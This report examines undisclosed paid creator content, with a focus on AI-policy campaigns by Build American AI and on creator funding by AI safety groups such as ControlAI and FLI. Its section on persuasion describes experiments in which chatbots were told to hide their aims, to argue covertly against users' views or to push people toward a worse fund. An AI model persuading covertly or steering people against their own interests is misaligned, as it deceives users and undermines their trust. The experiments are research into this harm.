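In 2023, consumer authorities from 22 EU countries manually checked the posts of 576 influencers. According to the European Commission, 558 of them had published commercial content, but only 112 of those (20%) systematically disclosed it. Some used vaguer wording than "ad", such as "collaboration" or a general thank-you to the brand. Only about a third of the profiles showed the disclosure without requiring viewers to click "read more" or scroll.

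These percentages count influencers rather than posts. An influencer who labels nine paid posts out of ten isn't disclosing systematically, so the sweep doesn't show that 80% of paid posts were unlabelled. Its definition of advertising also included influencers promoting their own products or brands, which involves no outside sponsor. About 40% of the influencers did this, and most of those didn't consistently disclose it.

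The sample leaned towards fashion, lifestyle and beauty, according to the Commission's press release, which the consumer protection network ICPEN republished as *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities*. The authorities marked 358 influencers for further investigation.

The most solid evidence comes from affiliate links, which pay a creator a commission on sales. Researchers can see the commercial tie in the link itself, so they don't have to infer it from the wording. Ershov and colleagues cite a 2018 study which found that 93% of posts with affiliate links on YouTube and 95% on Pinterest had no disclosure. Affiliate posts are only one kind of paid content, but these results make the high Twitter estimate more believable.

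Rates vary. Ershov and colleagues also cite an estimate of 40% to 60% for German Instagram influencers, who faced strict rules. On Twitter, tighter American guidance seems to have had little effect, as the average brand's share of unlabelled ads fell only from 98.4% in 2014 to 94.4% in 2021. When the FTC said in 2019 that labels should come at the start of a post, just nine of the 268 brands clearly changed where their labels appeared. Those nine, which included Disney and Best Buy, also began labelling a larger share of their ads.

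Some studies report much lower figures because they measure undisclosed ads as a share of all posts, whereas the 96% is a share of paid posts only. Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues (2024), in *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram*, followed 400 influencers in four countries and estimated that undisclosed ads made up 12.3% of all their posts. The comparable figure from the Twitter study is about 19%.

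Even creators known to a regulator often leave paid posts unlabelled. *Across Platforms and Languages* (Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2024) examined 292,315 posts by 150 influencers registered with the Dutch media authority and found that advertising was generally underdisclosed. Influencers with more followers weren't necessarily better at following the rules.

### Newer detection tools

Simple detection programs look for explicit signs such as #ad or a coupon code. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025) explains that these programs rarely flag a post wrongly but miss ads without such signs. Programs that learn from examples can pick up subtler patterns, and in one 2025 study cited in that paper, OpenAI's GPT-4o identified sponsored segments of YouTube videos with high accuracy. Programs of this second kind usually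 give no usable reason for their verdicts, so regulators and accused creators have difficulty checking them.

*Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026), a paper about finding ads in video transcripts, summarises an experiment in which language models had to decide whether a post was an ad and justify the answer under advertising law. The models did markedly worse on ambiguous posts, and they misread the evidence most often when the advertising was hidden.

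Better models won't fully solve this, because many programs learn what an ad looks like from posts with labels such as #sponsored, as *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) describes. They are best at finding hidden ads that resemble declared ones. They may miss a sponsorship that a creator hides by writing in an unusually personal style, and researchers would have no way of noticing.

### Whether people recognise an unlabelled ad

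Ershov and colleagues also removed the labels from labelled ads and showed them to Twitter users, 34% of whom failed to identify the posts as sponsored. In a small trial described in the working paper, ten people judged each post, and only one recognised an unlabelled ad for Snickers. Four out of ten failed to recognise a cereal promotion even though it began with #ad. The participants earned ten cents per answer, so some of them may not have read carefully.

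People scrolling through a feed probably notice less than the survey's respondents did, because nobody asks them whether they are looking at an ad. The survey also reports answers only for paid posts, so it can't show how often people suspect a creator who took no money. That mistake matters most to someone with a sincere but unpopular opinion about AI.

### What labels do to trust and persuasion

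The evidence is mixed on whether a label drives followers away, as creators often fear. Ershov and colleagues list studies in which disclosure made influencers seem less trustworthy or lost them followers, and others in which it raised engagement for some influencers. On Twitter, hidden ads got almost four times as many likes per follower as declared ones, but the declared ads came from much larger accounts, so the label may not explain the difference. Bertaglia and colleagues found that, in most of their comparisons, disclosed Instagram posts got no less engagement than undisclosed ones.

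Likes don't show whether a post changed anyone's mind. Several experiments in 2026 measured that, but with AI chatbots rather than creators. A chatbot argues with each person separately and has no long relationship with its audience, so the results are only a rough guide to how a label would affect viewers of a creator's video.

The most detailed of these studies, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), suggests that a label's content matters a great deal. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among participants who saw no label, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. It rose by only 6.3 points among those who also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the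 position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

Almost 98% of participants who saw the plain label remembered it, but nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them little new information. All participants had also heard that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy, and the chatbot still persuaded those who saw no instructions. This suggests that a bare "paid partnership" label might have less effect than a notice explaining what the payer wants. The instructions may have been unusually off-putting, though, because they revealed an attempt at concealment. Participants who saw them also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign.

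Other experiments found that warnings had little effect. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Telling participants beforehand that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, and their belief still fell by about 9 points. Forbidding the chatbot to use evidence did weaken it. People may not mind being persuaded if the arguments are good, or a general warning may be weaker than seeing the actual instructions. However, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief warning before the conversation gave people some protection.

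Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment on financial advice that bears more directly on the question of who pays. About 3,700 people chose between two index funds, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. The share who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34% when the chatbot advising them had instructions to promote the worse fund. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference. This is a second-hand account on an investment website, so it deserves less weight than the other results, but it gives some reason not to assume that people will discount a message once they know about the money.

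Hidden persuasion can also fail. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21.

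The experiment varied the amount of argument as well as the degree of openness, so it doesn't show that secrecy makes a message weaker. The covert chatbot had to wait for the user to raise the topic, whereas the open conversation was entirely about it. The covert chatbot most resembles a creator who occasionally slips a sponsor's view into videos about other things. A creator who is secretly paid to make a ten-minute video about an AI bill combines secrecy with concentrated argument, which the experiment didn't test.

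### Why the brand figures don't apply to AI policy

None of these studies measured how often creators leave labels off paid posts about AI policy, so it would be a mistake to apply the 96% figure to those posts, whether an industry-backed group or an AI safety group paid for them.

The Twitter method relies on sales language to identify paid posts. The researchers left out nonprofits and news organisations when they chose their brands, and when they ran the classifier on tweets about Brexit, it classed the vast majority as unpaid. They had expected this and took it as a sign that the classifier worked. But a paid tweet about Brexit would probably have been classed as unpaid too, because it would have had no discount code or holiday offer. The same is probably true of a paid post about chip exports.

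Researchers would need many labelled examples to train a new classifier on political posts, but few exist because American law rarely requires labels on paid posts about policy. Much of the relevant content is video, and Ershov and colleagues note that their method doesn't easily extend to video.

False positives would be an even bigger problem, since many people post about AI for free. Suppose 20 out of 10,000 posts about an AI bill are paid, and a new classifier is as accurate as the one in the Twitter study. It would find about 18 of the paid posts and wrongly flag about 818 unpaid ones. Anyone who published the list of flagged accounts would be wrong about 98% of them.

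The incentives to label also differ, and it isn't clear whether they make labels more or less common. Labels are likely to be rarer without a legal duty, and some contracts, like those reported in the Chorus case, forbid them. But a nonprofit may want credit for a video it supported, as ControlAI received from Rational Animations. A single rate for all policy content could therefore hide large differences between payers.

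The rate of missing labels would also depend on how researchers treat creator grants. It would be high if they counted everything a grant recipient publishes about AI as sponsored, and might be low if they counted only videos the funder specifically requested.

A more reliable approach would be to identify the paid posts from the payer's records and check each one for a label. Tom Steyer's campaign filings made a rough version of this possible, but nonprofits that pay for posts about AI legislation generally don't have to publish such records.

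## How industry-backed groups pay creators

In spring 2026, Build American AI, the nonprofit offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future, paid lifestyle creators to praise American AI on Instagram. Its marketing agency, SM4, then offered creators about $5,000 a video to warn about AI from China. The journalist Taylor Lorenz reported the campaign in WIRED in early May, after SM4 offered her money to take part. AI companies also pay creators directly to show their products, reportedly for much larger sums, but viewers can usually guess who sponsored those videos.

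### The group and its "grassroots" supporters

Lorenz and Johnston report in *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets* that the group was incorporated in Nevada in the summer of 2025 and began campaigning publicly in about October. A person familiar with the plans told Axios that it would spend eight figures (at least $10 million) on advertising by the following spring. The group mainly called for the federal government, rather than the states, to regulate AI. Leading the Future's two heads, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, said they would highlight what AI offers workers and challenge "misinformation being spread by ideological groups".

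In February 2026 the group said it had signed up more than 500,000 "grassroots advocates". According to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026), they were calling and writing to Congress and signing petitions, and the group wanted a million of them by the end of May. It said it had recruited them through online petitions and digital outreach.

Much of that outreach was paid advertising. Transformer found in Google and Meta's data that ads collecting sign-ups had cost between $500,000 and $600,000 by early March and had drawn 10 to 12 million views. The ads asked people to help the American AI industry "beat China" by leaving their contact details. If everyone on the list signed up through the ads, each name cost a little over a dollar, and the ads drew one sign-up for every 20 to 24 views. That rate is very high for online advertising, so some names may have come from elsewhere.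 Neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future answered Transformer's questions about the campaign.

The list appears to contain many real people, but it's hard to know what they support. One ad told viewers that "Congress must act now", which could appeal to someone who wants stricter rules for AI companies. But in the letter it drafted for supporters to send, the group asks legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival group Public First Action, called the list "vaporware", a term for software that is announced but never delivered. His description is probably too harsh, since even lukewarm supporters can send letters.

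A list of sign-ups is also useful even if hardly anyone on it does anything. Transformer compares it to Stand With Crypto, a nonprofit created by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Stand With Crypto gave candidates letter grades and organised visits to the Capitol, and its membership figures let the industry speak of "crypto voters" when politicians might otherwise have seen only a few rich donors. Paying for sign-ups is common in American politics, as Transformer notes, but the word "grassroots" is misleading because it suggests that the supporters organised themselves.

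### Lifestyle videos about American AI

Creators could reach people who would never click on a petition. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, about one in five Americans said they regularly got news from influencers, and the share was nearly twice as high among adults under 30. Emma Briant, who studies propaganda at the University of Notre Dame, told the Los Angeles Times that for followers it feels "like a friend is talking to you".

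In early April Megan Linke, who posts about family life and children's sports, published an Instagram video about how AI helps her stay organised and added that it was important to keep building AI in the United States. Around the same time Uche Madson, who posts about motherhood to 412,000 followers, said it was important to invest in American AI so the country would lead in innovation and job creation. Both women labelled their posts as ads but didn't name the advertiser, according to the WIRED passages in The Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2026). Neither replied to WIRED's request for comment.

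IBTimes UK describes another video in which a creator stands outdoors in front of an American flag, explains how AI helps with her daily life and says the country should keep its lead. Most of the content in these videos was ordinary. Linke's video gave a tip about running a household, followed by a sentence about industrial policy. The lines WIRED reported mention no bill or politician, so even a viewer who noticed the ad label would probably have guessed that a software company had paid.

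### The offers to warn about China

The next round of videos was to be more political. An SM4 employee told Lorenz that the client wanted creators to mention China and America and "why beating China is so important". The employee said the aim was to shift public debate subtly by presenting China's AI progress as a threat to Americans' safety and well-being. SM4 offered $5,000 for a TikTok video. At that price, 1% of a $10 million advertising budget would pay for 20 videos.

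Build American AI gave creators sample wording. In one sample, the speaker has "just learned" that China is trying hard to beat the United States in AI, worries that China could get "personal data from me and my kids" and take American jobs, and ends with "I'm Team USA!!!" IBTimes UK reports that in the suggested scripts, creators talk about AI while cooking or looking after children.

A parent who worries about Chinese companies collecting data could say all of this sincerely. But viewers who hear that a creator has "just learned" something will assume the creator came across it independently, when in this case it would have come from the sponsor's brief. The word "ad" in the caption doesn't fully correct that impression, because people expect an ad to exaggerate a product's qualities but not to make up events in the speaker's life.

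The campaign chose its audiences by politics as well as by interests. It started with left-leaning women who post about lifestyle and family, then sought left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and men who post about lifestyle, according to its briefing document for creators. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter regulation of large technology companies, considers this targeting deceptive and points out that a Republican operative answered WIRED's questions about the campaign. That is weak evidence of deception, because Vlasto is a longtime Democratic operative and campaigns normally try to reach people they haven't yet persuaded.

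Omitting the funder's name matters more because the videos targeted left-leaning viewers. They might have judged the videos differently if they had known the money was tied to a super PAC whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who also gave $25 million to Donald Trump's super PAC.

Some creators turned the offers down. They told WIRED they were uncomfortable with the focus on China and with turning lifestyle content into political messaging, according to IBTimes UK. It is unclear how many accepted. The posts by Linke and Madson came from the earlier round about American AI, and the public evidence about the China round is mainly offers and scripts.

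### What the Strahle post establishes

On 1 April Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million Instagram followers, posted a video with a message very close to Madson's, that Americans should invest in American technology so that the country keeps leading in innovation and job creation. WIRED reported that the post carried an ad label but didn't say who had paid. The Insider, a Russian investigative news outlet, later found that someone had edited the caption to add, after the ad label, a line expressing pride in working with Build American AI.

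The original label was already strong evidence that Strahle received money or some other benefit, and that it was for this video. Those are two of the five claims in an accusation of secret payment. Creators occasionally label unpaid posts out of caution, as Jay Gonzalez said he did in the race for governor of California, but that is unlikely here given what SM4 and other creators told WIRED about the campaign.

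The edit identifies Build American AI as the sponsor. The funding counts as confirmed because the recipient stated it, which is better evidence than any comparison of Strahle's wording with Madson's. The edit can't show whose money the group was spending, because Build American AI doesn't have to publish its donors.

The caption doesn't show whether Build American AI had a say over the content. Strahle's message resembles Madson's, which suggests that both creators worked from the same brief, and the group is known to have supplied wording for the China videos. Strahle therefore probably received some instructions, but nobody has published Strahle's contract or a draft with the sponsor's comments to confirm this. SM4 offered $5,000 for a TikTok video, but that doesn't establish what Strahle earned for an Instagram post.

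The video was labeled as an ad from the start and only the payer was undisclosed, so The Tech Oversight Project's description of the whole campaign as undisclosed advertising doesn't fully fit it. Federal law probably didn't require even the ad label, because the post promoted a policy, not a product. The edit came too late for people who had already watched, and an Instagram video usually gets most of its views in the first few days. It's unclear who asked for the change and whether WIRED's questions prompted it.

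### How the campaign came to light

The agency contacted Lorenz, who covers influencers and politics. She spoke to its employee, obtained the sample wording and the briefing document, and found several other creators who had received similar offers.

This evidence is much stronger than what outsiders can infer from finished posts. An offer that includes a price, a script and a client leaves little room for an innocent explanation, whereas similar wording, as in the posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act, can have one. Witnesses who had turned the money down also had no reason to protect the campaign or exaggerate their part in it.

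A campaign like this is hard to keep secret because the agency has to explain what it wants to many people before any of them has agreed to anything, and those who decline still have the emails. A payer that relies on a few creators it already knows would leave far fewer people who could expose it. Build American AI's campaign may therefore be well documented because SM4 recruited carelessly. The lack of a similar exposé about another group, on either side of the AI debate, is weak evidence that the group doesn't pay creators.

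The evidence has weak points. The SM4 employee is anonymous, and the other creators confirmed that they had received offers, which doesn't prove that the agency paid anyone. They also all relied on the agency's word about its client, so they would all have repeated any mistake SM4 made in naming it. Such a mistake is unlikely because WIRED reported that Build American AI had provided the briefing document, and the edit to Strahle's caption makes it even less likely. The labelled ad that Model Republic linked to Urban Legend also mentioned Build American AI, so SM4's campaign may not have been the group's only use of paid creators.

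According to Lorenz, the agency also said that it reported directly to Vlasto. The agency's statement is the only evidence for this, but if it is true, the super PAC's leadership was supervising a campaign that officially belonged to the nonprofit.

### What the groups and companies replied

OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them no funding or other support. Palantir, the data analytics company, also denied funding them. WIRED could not get a comment from Perplexity or Andreessen Horowitz. Leading the Future advertises the support of executives from all four companies. In Palantir's case, this probably refers to Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the company, now runs the investment firm 8VC, and backs the super PAC. The Tech Oversight Project calls the network "OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded" in the headline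 of its statement, which is more than the companies admit, because an executive's donation isn't a company's donation.

OpenAI's denial became harder to accept on 3 May, when Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's executive director, texted a reporter that OpenAI was one of "four separate entities" funding his project. He later added that the "corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, who run Leading the Future, the super PAC that funds Build American AI. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* published the messages and the responses to them. Jesse Hunt, a spokesperson for Leading the Future, said that neither the super PAC nor any affiliated group had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made all decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor Brockman and his wife had donated to Build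 American AI or been involved with it.

These statements conflict less than they seem to. The Brockmans gave to Leading the Future, which gave to Build American AI, and Leamer may have said "OpenAI" when he meant its president. If so, OpenAI's denials are literally true, but they don't explain why the man running the group believed that its corporate funders had a say. Hunt's statement that Vlasto and Moffatt decide everything is consistent with the agency's account that it reported to Vlasto.

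OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, says that the company doesn't direct the super PAC Leading the Future or have visibility into its operations, and that no outside political group speaks for OpenAI. It also says that groups campaigning on AI should be honest about whom they represent and shouldn't use astroturfing, meaning paid activity that imitates spontaneous public support. Some OpenAI employees had pressed for such a statement and welcomed it. Transformer objected that the post left out the role of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who had given advice when the super PAC was being set up. OpenAI replied that Lehane had previously acknowledged this role and was no longer involved.

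Critics think the distinction between an executive and a company matters little in practice. A pseudonymous OpenAI employee known as Roon wrote that the super PAC Leading the Future and OpenAI's policy staff had entirely opposite views on some issues. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, replied that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what the super PAC wants. They may both be right, since congressional staff can be mistaken about whom a lobbyist represents.

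Leading the Future and Build American AI have blamed contractors in other cases. In April, a watchdog reported that a contractor was using AI-generated "journalists" against critics of the industry. Leading the Future said a vendor had used the service without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship. In June, Build American AI acknowledged that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous accounts on X. SM4 would be harder to blame for the creator campaign, because Build American AI reportedly provided the sample lines and the briefing document.

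### Whether the China message is legitimate

People who want the United States to invest heavily in AI argue that competition with China is real and that the economy and national security depend on it. IBTimes UK notes that the American lead has narrowed and that China is quickly adopting AI across its industries. Many people hold this view without being paid for it, and a group that holds it is entitled to spend money promoting it.

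Build American AI had already run sign-up ads under its own name that used the phrase "beat China". The creator campaign spread much the same message through people whose followers trusted them on other subjects, and the posts WIRED found didn't disclose where the message came from. An academic quoted by WIRED said this kind of advertising is harmful because viewers think they are watching independent content. That objection applies whether or not the group's claims about China are true.

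The script is weaker than the general argument. It suggests that if China wins the race, it could get the personal data of American children. But a Chinese app can collect data whichever country leads in AI, though a privacy law might stop it. Sacha Haworth, who runs The Tech Oversight Project, accuses the AI super PACs of pretending that families must choose between national security and protections for their privacy and their children. The sample line doesn't say that outright, but it presents American success in AI as the way to keep children's data safe.

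### Product deals

AI companies pay creators far more to demonstrate their tools. The most quoted figure, from a February 2026 CNBC report, is that Microsoft and Google have paid individual creators between $400,000 and $600,000. Other outlets have repeated it with varying care. Mint's *Tech giants offer up to $600,000 to promote AI* states the payments as fact. Shibu (2026), in *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000*, attributes them to "sources". Aftermath's *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers* quotes CNBC's attribution to one person familiar with the deals, who wanted to remain anonymous because the terms are private.

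The range is plausible, but by the standard that applies to Build American AI it is reported, not confirmed. It also covers partnerships that last several months and usually include a series of posts, so comparing it directly with $5,000 for one TikTok video would exaggerate the difference. The price of a single post is a better comparison, and CNBC reports that some creators can charge as much as $100,000. In the same report, AJ Eckstein, who runs the agency Creator Match, spoke on the record about the large AI companies' budgets and said the companies "don't care to negotiate". As an agency head, Eckstein benefits when clients expect high prices, but advertising figures also suggest heavy spending. The research firm Sensor Tower puts US digital advertising by generative AI services at over $1 billion for 2025, up 126% in a year.

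OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also hire creators, and some companies add free travel, invitations to events and early access to new tools. The Federal Trade Commission's disclosure rules cover these benefits as well as cash.

Brandon Edelman, who has 1.7 million followers on Instagram and TikTok, filmed videos with the team behind Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. In them, he asks Copilot about dating, travel and whether he would still owe his credit card bills if he died. Fortune (2025) found that most of the videos appeared on Copilot's own TikTok account, where viewers can tell who paid without a label. But that account had only 176,000 followers, about a tenth of Edelman's audience. To reach the rest, a company has to put the video on the creator's account, where a label matters much more because the sponsor is less obvious.

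Labels on creators' own accounts tend to be vague. Everything-PR's *Influencer Disclosures* (2026) examined the wording of 53 posts from various industries, including 39 Instagram captions. Of those captions, 26 used some form of the word "partner" and only seven used "#ad". The sample is small and isn't specific to AI. "Partner" is a weaker word than "ad" because it can describe anything from a free sample to a yearly contract, but it normally appears with a brand's name. Strahle's first caption, by contrast, clearly disclosed the payment but didn't name the payer.

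Some product promotion is undisclosed, such as the unlabelled TikTok videos for the study app Jenni. Viewers still know which product they are being urged to try and can guess who benefits. This is much harder to guess when a parent says that America should lead in AI, because AI companies, investors, chipmakers or political groups could be paying, or the parent may not be paid at all.

A long product deal may also affect a creator's unsponsored videos. A creator who earns half a million dollars from Microsoft over several months has an obvious reason to criticize AI companies less when discussing a new law, and nobody would require or expect a label on the later video. Whether this happens is unknown, and it would be very hard to prove because the evidence would mostly be criticism that the creator never made.

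Many creators refuse all AI money. Jack Lepiarz, who performs at Renaissance fairs and has more than 7 million followers as Jack the Whipper, told CNBC that he turns down every offer to promote AI because he can't support something that will make it harder for "normal people to make a living". Others gave environmental or artistic reasons, or feared that their followers would turn on them. Agencies say the backlash is strongest against tools that generate images and video. Creators who fear a backlash but take the money anyway have a reason to make the sponsorship label as inconspicuous as they can.

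## How AI safety groups fund creators

Groups that warn about AI also pay creators. ControlAI sponsors entire videos on established YouTube channels, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives grants, and two programmes in the San Francisco Bay Area have housed creators for weeks while they made videos. Some of these groups have been more willing to be named than Build American AI was in its lifestyle videos. But a viewer can follow a funded creator for months without hearing about the money, because a grant or a free stay isn't tied to any one video.

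### Why the groups turned to creators

According to a Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, wealthy donors who feared a catastrophe from AI spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade trying to convince universities, think tanks and governments of the danger. The wider public was harder to interest. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans working on AI safety, found that people ranked extinction lowest among possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on relationships.

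Videos looked like a cheap way to reach people. In 2025 Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, planned a three-month paid fellowship for 20 creators. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* estimated that each dollar spent on AI safety videos bought about 120 minutes of viewing, and called this "attention arbitrage". The estimate doesn't show how many viewers changed their minds.

ControlAI had a more practical reason to pay creators, since few people watched its own videos. The videos on its YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million.

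### ControlAI's sponsored videos

ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, which it defines as AI more powerful than any person, company or nation. The group says on its website, *Superintelligent AI*, that it briefs journalists and creators and helps them "produce top-tier educational content". That passage doesn't mention payment, but the Washington Post article describes some of the collaborations as paid. The best known is Hank Green's SciShow episode, which had 1.8 million views by April 2026. The article gives no price for it.

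AI safety groups tend to approach creators who explain science or already cover AI. The article names the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers, and Catherine Goetze, who gives tips on TikTok about using AI. Being approached doesn't show that any of them took money.

The videos support a lobbying campaign. ControlAI says that more than 125 British lawmakers back its campaign, partly because they have received thousands of messages from the public. Its website helps visitors write to their representatives, so viewers who follow a link from a sponsored video can end up lobbying for a ban. *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (Ji, 2026) quotes a TIME report that the group also wrote a British bill and was consulted on an American one. In this respect, ControlAI's videos are issue advocacy, like Build American AI's.

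Less is public about who funds ControlAI. According to Ji, its only publicly named funder is the investor who led Anthropic's first large funding round. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee and major donor to AI safety causes, led that round. Ji is a hostile commentator who had to correct this article after its headline exaggerated ControlAI's part in the American bill, so the claim needs confirmation from a better source. If it is right, viewers who learn that ControlAI sponsored a video still know little about where the money originally came from.

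Some critics think ControlAI really works for the AI industry. Carl Brown, a software developer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, said it felt like "a propaganda arm of the AI industry". fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025) agrees and argues that ControlAI's licensing proposals would destroy the freely available AI models that compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. This could explain why a large company might like licensing, but it doesn't explain well why one would want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which would hurt the companies trying to build it more than anyone else.

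### What viewers were told

The table compares five videos and shows connected with these groups.

| Video or show | What viewers could see | Is the funding confirmed? |
|---|---|---|
| Rational Animations' film on where AI progress might lead | Thanks to ControlAI at the end for making the film possible | Yes, by the channel's own credit |
| SciShow's *We've Lost Control of AI* | A recommendation of ControlAI at the end, and an appeal in the description to use its campaign tools | Yes, Green's channel made it as a paid post |
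| MinuteEarth's *Three Specific Ways AI Could Kill Us All* | A link to ControlAI's campaign at the top of the description | No |
| *AI Doesn't Need To Be Self-Aware To Be Dangerous* | A "partnership" with FLI, in the description | No, the wording doesn't mention money |
| Doom Debates, a talk show on AI risk | A request for donations and the name of the charity that handles them | Yes, the show says it relies on donors, but doesn't list them beside the episode |

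Critics of SciShow were already calling ControlAI the sponsor in 2025, months before the Washington Post article. For example, *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts* promises to investigate "the sponsor, Control AI". The sponsorship was therefore probably visible to anyone who looked for it, but a viewer who stopped halfway through could easily have missed the recommendation at the end.

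The MinuteEarth video shows why accusations of undisclosed sponsorship call for caution. The description of Goldenberg's *Three Specific Ways AI Could Kill Us All* starts by urging viewers to "take action to prevent the AI apocalypse" and links to ControlAI. It then lists the channel's merchandise, staff and academic references but doesn't mention a sponsor. A team that had just spent weeks reading about misaligned AI might well add such a link without being paid. YouTube puts paid-promotion notices on the video itself, so the lack of a statement in the description doesn't establish whether there was an undisclosed sponsor.

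*Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, a video that criticises SciShow, Kurzgesagt and Kyle Hill, could also mislead a careless reader. Its description lists ControlAI as the sponsor of "some of these videos" without specifying which. SciShow is the confirmed case, and it would be unfair to count the other two channels as sponsored only because they appear alongside it.

On the page for one episode of Doom Debates, host Liron Shapira describes the show as a "fiscally sponsored project" of Manifund. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that lets a project collect tax-deductible donations under its legal status. The money usually comes from other people, so a viewer might mistake Manifund, an intermediary, for the source of the funding.

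### The Future of Life Institute's grants

FLI started its grant programme for creators in 2025. According to the programme's application form, FLI planned to spend $100,000 a month, and by April 2026 it had funded 30 projects. A full year at that rate would come to $1.2 million, or $40,000 per project, but FLI may have spent less.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists examples of what its *Digital Media Accelerator* might fund, including a TikTok account with daily AI news, a newsletter about new safety research and a podcast on progress towards human-level AI. The programme favours creators who already have a following and are willing to discuss AI safety regularly. In September 2026, FLI announced that it was prioritising three subjects: the AI industry's "race-to-replace" people, harms and incidents caused by advanced AI, and the possibility of losing control of it.

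These conditions concern the subject, and the page doesn't include a requirement to submit scripts or drafts. But FLI chooses whom to fund, so it can get the message it wants by picking creators who already believe it. It describes the programme as a way to spread awareness of the risks, and says on the same page that AI companies are "recklessly racing" towards systems they can't control. A creator who suspects that the danger is exaggerated could apply, but would probably not be funded.

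FLI requires every grant recipient to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform". This is a much better rule than the secrecy that the Chorus contracts reportedly imposed, but "appropriate" could mean several things. Mateus De Sousa, who makes videos about AI politics, received FLI money to work full-time for a year. A creator with such a grant who posts four short videos a week would post about 200 in a year, and could name FLI in every video or thank it once in a channel profile that few viewers open.

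A labelled sponsorship is simpler for viewers than a grant because the notice appears with the paid message. A grant pays for the creator's time, so it is hard to tell which videos it funded. In the Manifund proposal *Grow an AI safety TikTok channel to reach tens of millions*, for example, a creator who was posting daily videos about AI safety asked for money to continue for the remaining 20 weeks of the year, and offered to work for five weeks if donors gave $10,000, or $2,000 a week. Manifund publishes such requests, so a reporter can find them, but someone who comes across one of the videos would have to know about the site to look there.

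The same creator might make a video about AI after the grant has run out. That video would be unpaid, although it might not exist without the audience the grant helped to build. Most people would not expect a label on it, but they might want to know about the earlier grant if the video praised the group that gave it.

### The Frame Fellowship

A recent UCLA graduate co-founded the Frame Fellowship with Austin Chen after turning down a consulting job, moving to the Bay Area to work on AI safety and deciding that the field lacked communicators. The graduate ran the first eight-week programme from January to March 2026. The call for applications, *The Frame Fellowship*, offered flights, housing, a stipend, meals and production help. Fellows also met well-known AI safety creators such as Rob Miles.

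The founder reports in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants, published over 260 pieces in eight weeks and reached an estimated 7 million views. That is an average of about three pieces a week per fellow and 27,000 views per piece, though a few hits probably account for much of the total. The founder was looking for donors and partners at the time, and so had an incentive to choose the most flattering figures.

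Frame's organisers are public, but its original funders are harder to identify. An accepted fellow who was raising money on Manifund described the programme as presented by Manifund, Mox and a group called Explainable, in partnership with ControlAI, the nonprofit CivAI and the media company EO. The list doesn't identify the donors whose money paid for the flights and stipends. The fellow's request included travel and living costs, which Frame had promised to cover in its call for applications.

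The rule that 60% of fellows' output had to deal with AI's effects on society allowed very different kinds of work. Janet Oganah discusses AI mainly in relation to jobs, for a TikTok audience that is about 70% women. Another fellow, Michael Trazzi, organised a protest of more than 200 people outside the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Neither the 60% rule nor the founder's account mentions a requirement to tell viewers about the fellowship.

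The prospect of later support may have influenced the fellows more than the rule did. The founder says 60% of them, which would be six or seven people, later received funding, contracts or partnerships from groups including FLI and ControlAI. This is a normal result for a training programme, and it helps creators who would otherwise have to stop. But a fellow deciding what to say in week six could expect some of their most likely future funders to be watching.

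Frame's second round, from 7 September to 15 November 2026, brought some creators closer to the funders. The founder had advertised a new track in which fellows would work inside AI safety groups to "amplify your messages". *Meet the Fellows* lists 14 people, six of whom were due to work with a named organisation. One, a product manager with 50,000 followers, was to turn the Center for AI Safety's research into content for the public. A creator in that position is more like a press officer than an independent commentator, and viewers would need to know about the arrangement to judge the videos properly.

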